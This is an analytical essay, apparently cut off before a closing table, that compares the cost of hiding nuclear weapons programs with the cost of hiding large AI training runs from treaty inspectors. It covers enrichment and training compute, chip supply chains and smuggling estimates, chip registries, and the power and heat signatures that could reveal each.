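# Why the costs of hiding nuclear programs do not predict the costs of hiding AI training

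## What hiding a program costs, and how the two products are made

Several states have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret, and the secrecy made their programs more expensive, slower and less productive. A government or company that hid a large AI training run would also face costs, but these are hard to estimate because no treaty limits AI training today, so inspectors have never caught anyone breaking one. The nuclear record is the obvious place to look instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses that record to study how inspectors might check compliance with an agreement on AI. The question here is whether the costs of hiding nuclear programs can also serve as an estimate of the costs of hiding AI training.

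The concealment penalty is the extra money, time or lost output that a program accepts in order not to be seen, compared with the same program run openly by the same people. The open version usually never existed, so the penalty has to be estimated. Iran's penalty, for example, is hard to estimate. When Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, the program had been under way in secret for more than 15 years, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Hiding probably accounts for some of those years, but Iran was also learning a hard technology from purchased blueprints and parts, which would have taken time in the open as well.

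The penalty takes three forms: higher cost, slower work and smaller output.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an engineering study, describes a more expensive way for a state to hide an AI data center. It found that an undersea facility with the computing power of 100,000 leading AI chips is technically feasible, but at "significant cost and timeline premiums", mainly because large training runs need a great deal of hands-on maintenance. Such a facility would make sense only for an operator whose main aim was concealment. The study also judged ordinary industrial buildings to be an easier option. A sensible program would choose the cheapest method that works, so the underwater premium is better read as an upper limit on the penalty for hiding than as an estimate of it.

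Political scientists have described slower work more than any other drawback of hiding a nuclear program. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Vipin Narang sorts the states that actively pursued nuclear weapons into sprinters, which built as fast as they could, states that a great power sheltered, and hiders. A summary on the e-book service Perlego describes the hiders' strategy as "prioritizing secrecy over speed" and names Iraq and Syria among them. Narang expects many future programs to follow this strategy. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of the book, explains that most of the remaining candidates are too vulnerable to military or economic pressure to sprint.

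A program can also stay hidden by staying small, and the clearest AI example comes from a modeled scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply and use of AI chips. Its *AI 2040* announcement presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A covert project working with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The project's lower output makes it take longer, and a planner can often exchange one form of the penalty for another in this way.

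### How a state makes fissile material

A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Wood and colleagues consider producing this material the most difficult step in building a weapon.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Fuel for most power reactors needs 3 to 5%, while weapons designers usually want around 90%. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by the small difference in their mass.

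Two enrichment methods matter for the history of secret programs. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each step raises the ratio of light to heavy atoms by a factor of no more than 1.004, so a diffusion plant repeats the step many times, using hundreds or thousands of large compressors. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a tall cylinder at high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall. Wood and colleagues put the corresponding factor for a centrifuge at 1.2 to 1.5, so a centrifuge plant can be far more compact. It also uses about one-fiftieth of the electricity of a diffusion plant, according to *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

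Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. The quantity depends on how much uranium the plant processes, what the uranium contained at the start and how far the plant enriches it. The formula gives each stream of uranium a value per kilogram that depends only on its share of uranium-235, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Separative work is the value of the enriched product plus the value of the depleted waste, minus the value of the original feed. The calculation does not depend on the type of machine, so a separative work unit (SWU) is the same amount of work in a diffusion plant as in a centrifuge plant, even though the two use vastly different amounts of electricity.

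The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, defines a significant quantity as the amount of fissile material from which it assumes a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, that amount is 25 kg of uranium-235. Boyer's rule of thumb is that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, so a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about a year.

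Centrifuge technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons uses. Wood and colleagues point out that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

States make plutonium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A separate chemical plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. A state that takes this route has to hide both the reactor and the chemical plant. Syria failed to hide its reactor, which Israeli jets bombed in 2007, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

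### How a developer trains a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training begins with nearly random weights. The developer's computers run text or other data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the developer stops the run. The trained model is the resulting file of weights. Running the trained model to answer questions or do work is called inference.

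Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, measured in FLOP. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, an openly released model from Meta with 405 billion weights. The formula implies that it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

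Developers do this work on specialized chips. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. One H100 sustains very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and 16 would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five years.

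FLOP and SWU both measure an amount of work, regardless of which machine does it. The work done equals capacity multiplied by time, so a hidden plant or data center with a quarter of the capacity needs four times as long to do the same work.

But enrichment and training differ in whether a given result takes a fixed amount of work. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce 25 kg of uranium-235, and a new machine does not change it. No comparable constant links a number of FLOP to a particular ability in a model, and the compute needed for a given ability tends to fall as methods improve. AI chips are also more strongly dual-use than centrifuges, because the same chips can do both training and inference without being rebuilt.

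### From whom a developer would hide

The rules now in force give developers little reason to hide a training run. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Rahman's summary, California's SB 53 requires developers who train models above 10^26 FLOP to publish information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until it lapsed in January 2025. None of these rules forbids a training run, and few developers would rebuild a data center to disguise it just to avoid testing and reporting requirements.

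A ban would change the calculation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the strictest detailed proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and they propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its main limits are these:

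- The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The estimate for GPT-5 is 66 times the proposed ceiling, so the ban would cover training runs much smaller than those behind models that companies already sell. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

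Under an agreement of this kind, a developer would have to hide from an international inspectorate, the intelligence agencies of the other parties and, unless its own government was complicit, domestic police. They would all look for signatures, which are traces such as heat, power draw, emissions or purchases that let an outsider detect an activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, data center suppliers' records, and inspections of suspect sites among the available methods. It also borrows the IAEA's practice of design information verification, which inspectors could use to check that a declared data center has no hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds human sources and analysis of power grids, where 100,000 H100s would appear as a load of about 130 MW.

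Some AI chips are already hard to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world holds 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, and the others are unattributed. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location is not always known.

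Chip smuggling is the closest thing to observed concealment in AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. This is evidence about hiding purchases from American officials, and it has little bearing on what it would cost to run those chips secretly for months while foreign inspectors searched for them. Estimates of that cost rely on engineering data and on models whose results depend on what their builders assume about the inspectors.

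The penalty that hiding imposed on a nuclear program also depended on how well others searched for it. The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on sites that states had declared to inspectors, and Baker finds that they repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The weapons programs they missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close, and governments then strengthened the inspections considerably. What those earlier programs spent on secrecy therefore reflects a weaker search than a program would face today. The evidence is also lopsided. Narang told MIT that most hiders get caught along the way, and analysts know far more about those programs than about any that stopped without being noticed.

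### Seven places where secrecy costs something

The total penalty is easier to examine in seven parts, which cover most of what a hidden program must pay for or give up.

| Component | Fissile material | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Uranium and the equipment to process it | AI chips |
| Power | Electricity for enrichment; heat from a reactor | Electricity for the chips and their cooling |
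| Dispersal | Several small plants in place of a large one | Distributed training: one model on chips at several separate sites |
| Cover | Weapons work inside a declared civilian facility | Restricted training inside a declared data center |
| Product | Kilograms of metal to store, guard and move | Model weights, which are a file |
| Quantity | At least one significant quantity per bomb | Enough compute for the ability the developer wants |
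| People | Scientists, workers and suppliers who must keep quiet | Researchers, technicians and suppliers who must keep quiet |

Someone who says that "secrecy doubles the cost" has rolled all of this into one multiplier. For the components that appear in a budget, that multiplier is a weighted average. If component i makes up a share s of the open program's cost, and hiding multiplies that part by m, then the overall multiplier is

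M = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ

Some invented figures show how easily applying the nuclear cost multiplier to AI can mislead. Suppose an open nuclear program spends 20% of its budget on inputs, 50% on plant and power, and 30% on people. Hiding it raises the cost of inputs by half, triples the cost of plant and power, and leaves the cost of people unchanged, so the overall multiplier is 2.1. Now suppose an AI developer spends 70% on chips, 10% on power and buildings, and 20% on people. If hiding has the same effect on each part, the overall multiplier is only 1.55, because the budget is divided differently. In reality, the effects on each part also differ between the two programs, and some of those differences raise the total while others lower it.

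Product and quantity do not fit into the formula. Quantity determines how much work a program must hide, and the nature of the product affects how long it must hide it. The components also interact. Splitting a project among many sites reduces the power draw at each one but requires more staff and suppliers, which adds people who might talk. A multiplier from the nuclear record therefore applies to AI only to the extent that each component is similar in the two technologies, both in size and as a share of the whole.

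## Acquiring uranium and acquiring chips

Uranium is easy to obtain at the start of its supply chain and harder to handle unnoticed at each later step. AI chips follow the reverse pattern. Very few factories can make them, but once sold, they are ordinary commercial goods that companies hold by the million.

Mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes of uranium a year, and a weapons program needs little of it. A plant that starts with natural uranium and discards waste containing 0.3% uranium-235 uses about 6 tonnes to produce one significant quantity at 90% enrichment. But the program must also convert the uranium to a gas, enrich it and, for a weapon, convert it to metal. The equipment for these steps has few civilian customers outside the nuclear fuel industry, where a handful of companies do most of the world's enrichment, so an order from anyone else stands out.

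### Whether a state can build centrifuges alone

Governments have long tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting exports of this equipment. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that such restrictions no longer work. He claimed that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could cover.

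He relied mainly on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret studies by the American and British governments. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that limited access to technology held states back until the 1970s and 1980s, but not afterward. He counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He attributed this to states' growing industrial abilities, since the technology itself had not advanced. He also found, according to MIT News, that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

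*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), a blog post that cites Kemp's article, describes an enrichment plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. If that is right, a state can avoid the purchases most likely to expose it by making the enrichment machines at home. Keeping the program secret would mainly slow it down, because the state would have to learn how to make them.

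In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins praised the research in Kemp's article but doubted that it would settle whether to restrict the supply of technology or to address states' reasons for wanting the bomb. He wrote that American specialists had disagreed about this since 1945.

The best-known centrifuge programs also give some reason to doubt that building centrifuges alone is easy, because the states behind them got technology from abroad. Pakistan started from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European enrichment company, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never built a working plant from what it bought, and Iran still needed many years of secret work. A defender of Kemp can answer that states buy designs because buying looks quicker, so the purchases do not prove that they had no alternative.

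Building a working enrichment plant is also much harder than building a working centrifuge. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes many machines running together reliably for months, and some governments manage that kind of project badly. The record of the twenty countries is weaker evidence about states that never tried, because states that start centrifuge programs tend to have engineers to staff them.

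One can also accept Kemp's technical claim but dispute the policy he drew from it. Export controls that cannot stop a program may still delay it by years, and they push buyers to evade them in ways that intelligence agencies can notice.

These objections weaken the claim about nearly all states more than they weaken a narrower claim about technically capable ones. The narrower claim is enough for a comparison with AI, since any state able to train a large model in secret would have plenty of engineers.

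### Where AI chips come from

Making the equipment at home is far less realistic for AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of them, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC and the memory makers depend on machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced type, and each one weighs 165 tons.

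Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, limit chip production more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used over 90% of both the memory and the advanced packaging in 2025. They used only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor output, with phones and other products taking much of the rest. TSMC essentially controls the packaging as well, according to Epoch AI. A secret chipmaker that obtained finished processors would therefore still be short of memory and packaging.

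China is the best test of how hard it is to make AI chips outside this chain. US export controls cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, so it has had to rely on other manufacturers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030. Huawei is doing this openly in one of the world's largest industrial economies, and a program that also had to hide its factories would do worse.

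A secret chip industry could matter, however, even if it produced only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, or more than 14 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that is about 145,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do a 10^26 FLOP training run in roughly three weeks. But even a modest chip industry needs large plants and machines that very few suppliers make, whereas Kemp's centrifuge plant needs a room and a few dozen people.

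### Who holds the chips already sold

By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's. The world's total computing capacity in AI chips was then about 22 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 is roughly 3% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

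Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which bases the figures on customs records and includes chips made in China.

An inspectorate could start easily with those five owners but would find everyone else much harder to inspect. Epoch AI attributes a "significant minority" of the world's AI compute to a loose category of other owners, including dozens of small cloud companies, research laboratories, government-backed projects and firms that bought chips for their own use.

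OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies that also rent to thousands of other customers. Epoch AI found that the five best-supplied AI developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest is used for many other purposes, from scientific research to choosing which advertisements people see. AI chips have so many ordinary uses that nobody needs a cover story to own them, whereas a state that wants enrichment centrifuges can give only one ordinary reason, which is to make reactor fuel.

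### What smuggling adds to the price of a chip

US export controls have created a black market in chips, and two research groups have estimated its size in detail. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They used press investigations to set plausible ranges for the number of Chinese sellers and for how many chips each sold in a year, then ran a simulation that multiplied the two and allowed for unreliable reporting. Their median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

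As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although the researchers describe these data as patchy and probably unreliable. They also write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but a range starting at 10,000 does not support that much confidence.

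Epoch AI later extended the estimate through 2025 by making separate estimates from the export side and the Chinese side of the trade. For the export side, it collected public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the Chinese side, it used a version of the CNAS method, which gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 660,000.

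Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has made a third estimate. The table shows all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

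These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its model. Two alleged cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The most important number in the export-side model is the share of smuggling that is detected. Nobody has measured that share for chips, so Epoch AI set its median at 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

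Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

Even the low estimates amount to a lot of hardware. The central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is slightly more than the 615,000 that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But the smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, and a covert project would have to bring enough of them under its control.

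The concealment penalty depends more on the price of these chips than on their number. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost substantially more than legal ones in the United States, and that sellers could deliver within weeks. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one of its cases, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, and in another, $50 million of hardware sold for $103 million. Concealment therefore seems to multiply this part of the budget by between 1 and about 2.

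Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. If their share is 58%, a 50% markup on both would raise the total cost of a program by 29%.

That modest percentage can amount to a large sum. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, 100,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion, and a 50% markup would add $1.7 billion. The markup would be 85 times the lowest price given for Kemp's centrifuge plant, $20 million. At the launch price, $20 million would buy about 590 H100s. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and those chips could complete a run of that size in about seven weeks.

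The markup on smuggled chips would probably be higher under a treaty. Smugglers now have to evade an American enforcement agency that had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2024. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise online. If China had signed a treaty and meant to keep it, its police would be looking for these dealers. If China were cheating, the dealers would be safe at home, but chipmakers and their governments would be watching exports much more closely than they do now.

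### Buying before the controls begin

A developer that expects a ban can avoid smuggling by buying chips before the ban takes effect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export rules, so the sales were legal and the buyers did not need to hide them. The chips were weak for training, however, and added up to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

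Chinese companies may also have stockpiled high-bandwidth memory ahead of new US controls. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's supply went somewhere other than the four big American chip designers. It considers this consistent with reports of stockpiling, although the figure also includes any errors in its model.

Buying chips early costs more because chips improve. The computation that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, so a developer who buys a year early pays about 32% more for the same computing power than one who waits, and a developer who buys two years early pays about 74% more. If the chips sit in a warehouse, this extra expense is a cost of concealment. But the owner can rent them out or use them for ordinary work until the controls take effect, which may offset the expense entirely.

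A state has much less of this freedom when it buys enrichment equipment. Export controls have covered this equipment for decades, and there are so few buyers that even a legal one draws attention. A state can openly build a plant to make reactor fuel, but that brings inspectors to the site.

A developer that waits until the controls are in force will find it much harder to acquire chips. It could divert new chips from a supply chain that inspectors are watching or look for old ones that nobody has registered.

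### Counting chips or searching for sites

A treaty's inspectors could focus on finding secret data centers or on tracking chips. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both but says tracking chips will probably be more reliable. One reason is that a covert data center may be difficult to detect. Another is that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one, so inspectors who found only the large sites could miss a large run. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would restrict, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

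Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers gives some support to their doubts about site searches. In early 2026 the map still covered only a minority of the world's AI compute, even though most owners of these data centers make no effort to hide them. An intelligence agency would have better tools than a small research institute, but it would also be looking for sites whose owners were trying to hide them.

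The nuclear comparison is most useful when applied to the supply chain. Kemp concluded that controlling technology would fail for centrifuges because too many states could make their own. That conclusion does not carry over to new AI chips, because inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every chip as it left. Servers in different parts of the world could also locate a new chip by measuring how long it takes to respond. Scher and Thiergart caution that this method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and that someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

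A registry may miss chips sold before it existed. Scher and Thiergart's method is to locate every chip at a starting date and then make sure that none leaves unnoticed. Cameras and regular counts can handle the second step, but the first relies on owners to declare what they have. If an owner never declares a chip, later counts will not show it as missing.

Sales records can fill part of the gap. A chip designer usually records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips, so inspectors would have to trace each batch through several more companies. In the Megaspeed case, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison showed that about 50,000 might be missing, but not where they were or whether anyone had broken the law.

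To leave fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents unregistered, the initial count would have to include more than 99.5% of the stock at the end of 2025. The ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite leave more than a fifth of the world's chips untraced. Inspectors with legal powers would do much better than researchers working from public records, but if they missed 1.5%, as the AI Futures Project expects two cooperating governments would, about 330,000 H100-equivalents would be unregistered.

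Older chips would become somewhat less of a problem for inspectors over time. If sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year and every new chip went into the registry, the older stock would be only about a sixth of the total after two years. Old chips also fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But superseded chips still work, and a limit measured in FLOP can be broken just as easily with old hardware. If a treaty also stopped the production of new chips, the older stock's share of the total would stop shrinking.

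So Scher and Thiergart's preference is well founded for chips not yet made, but inspectors would have to rely more on site searches and informants to find those already in circulation. Governments could limit that problem by starting the registry before they agree on a ban, and Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks that need an early start. At recent growth rates, the stock of unregistered chips grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year without a registry.

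## Electricity, heat and cooling

An AI chip missing from a registry is easy to overlook in a warehouse. Once it starts training a model, it draws power, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that has to leave the building. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors who have lost track of them can still look for the electricity and heat. Uranium enrichment once had the same weakness because it used huge amounts of electricity. More efficient machines have since removed most of that weakness, while the largest AI data centers now draw more power than the whole American enrichment effort did in 1945.

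### From a city's worth of power to one generator

The United States enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, calculates from wartime records that the complex used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, an average of 269 MW. That was about 0.9% of the country's electricity, equal to the use of 1.2 million average Americans at the time. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the power station for K-25, the site's gaseous diffusion plant, became the largest steam electric plant in the world.

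Some accounts exaggerate these numbers. Kemp wrote in a 2014 article that K-25 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, in a passage that Milan quotes, and he repeated the comparison in a 2025 lecture at MIT. That comparison is hard to reconcile with Reed's figures. The site's power lines could deliver 310 MW, of which 200 MW was for Y-12, a separate plant that sorted the isotopes with electromagnets. That left at most 110 MW for K-25 and everything else. Detroit's roughly 1.6 million residents would have used about 360 MW at the national average per person. Reed found a similar error in the autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the district. Nichols claimed that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the nation's power, which is about 16 times too high.

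Kemp's description of a modern plant is better supported. He writes that a single diesel generator could power the cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant. Habib (2007) had already reached similar estimates in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*. He calculated that a plant of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani model, would need about 200 kW and 500 square meters. It would produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, slightly less than one significant quantity.

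Running all year, such a plant would use about 1.75 GWh, or 350 kWh per SWU. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) gives about 2,400 kWh per SWU for gaseous diffusion, so even this fairly basic centrifuge needs a seventh as much. Boyer's ratio of one-fiftieth, which presumably describes better machines, implies about 48 kWh per SWU. In his lecture, Kemp said that K-25 covered 44 acres and could supply 20 bombs a year. About 2,500 centrifuges in a building the size of a gymnasium could now do the same work, using as much power as an ordinary office building.

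### How enrichment lost its heat signature

A diffusion plant is so large and hot that satellite images can show whether it is running. Bernstein tested this on the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, using thermal images in which each pixel covered 120 by 120 meters. He calculated that the machinery would keep the roofs at least 5 to 6 °C warmer than the surrounding air, and usually 10 to 15 °C warmer. All three process buildings stood out in both images. In the later one, from 1994, a building where operators had shut down most of the equipment looked cooler than its neighbors. Bernstein still advised against relying on thermal images alone, because wind blurs the signal and an owner could try to conceal the heat. He thought inspectors could best use them to decide when a visit was worthwhile.

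Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015) applied the same idea to a Chinese plant whose status was uncertain because some Chinese accounts suggested that the country had moved all its enrichment to centrifuges. The plant's two long halls were visibly warmer than the land around them, which suggests that it was still operating.

The method fails for centrifuges. Bernstein estimated that a centrifuge plant has about a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same capacity and uses about a tenth of the energy. Such a plant would have filled at most one pixel in his images. Habib looked instead at the electromagnetic radiation from the centrifuges' motors. He found that a detector might pick it up 0.5 to 3 km from a plant of 1,000 machines, but only from much closer if anything shielded the motors, so an inspector would already need to know roughly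 where to look. Escaping gas also gives inspectors little to detect, because the pressure inside the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out.

Neither power use nor heat revealed the centrifuge program in any of the cases Kemp describes. The United States learned of Iran's program by watching the people involved, and North Korea disclosed its own. According to Kemp, Libya's program went unnoticed for 16 years and China's for about 21. American intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. Some of these periods include early research, when there was no plant to see, so they overstate how long a working plant stayed hidden.

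A state that makes plutonium still has to get rid of heat. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so a reactor that made this much in a year would release about 22 MW of heat continuously. That is more than 100 times the load of Habib's centrifuge plant and close to the load of a large training run, so a secret reactor is a better nuclear comparison for this part of the penalty than a secret centrifuge plant.

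### How much power a training run needs

AI hardware uses a lot of power in a small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet slightly over 2 meters tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The rack covers about half a square meter of floor and draws over 100 kW, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Two of these racks use as much electricity as Habib's entire centrifuge plant.

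The biggest sites hold thousands of racks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first, at about 1,037 MW as of November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, and that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

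A covert developer would not need a site of this size. Suppose it wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-5, on H100s that each sustain 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kW:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW = 97 million kWh, or 97 GWh

The developer needs about 8,000 chips and an average of 11 MW to finish the run in a year, or about 29,000 chips and 40 MW to finish it in 100 days.

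The hardware assumptions come from a real system, the first Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, needed about 300 MW, and had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10^20 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. That is 1.5 kW and 10^15 operations a second per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 1.3 kW per chip, based on Nvidia's data sheet for the server. The assumed 1.4 kW lies between the two.

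The least certain assumption is that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. At 30% the run would take 130 GWh, and at 50% it would take 78 GWh. Newer hardware needs less energy. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which implies about 0.85 kW for each H100-equivalent before cooling. On that hardware the run would use about 59 GWh, and it could finish in less than three days if it used the whole site.

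Energy use rises in proportion to the size of a training run, so the comparison with enrichment depends heavily on which runs a treaty forbids. The table applies the H100 assumptions to runs of different sizes.

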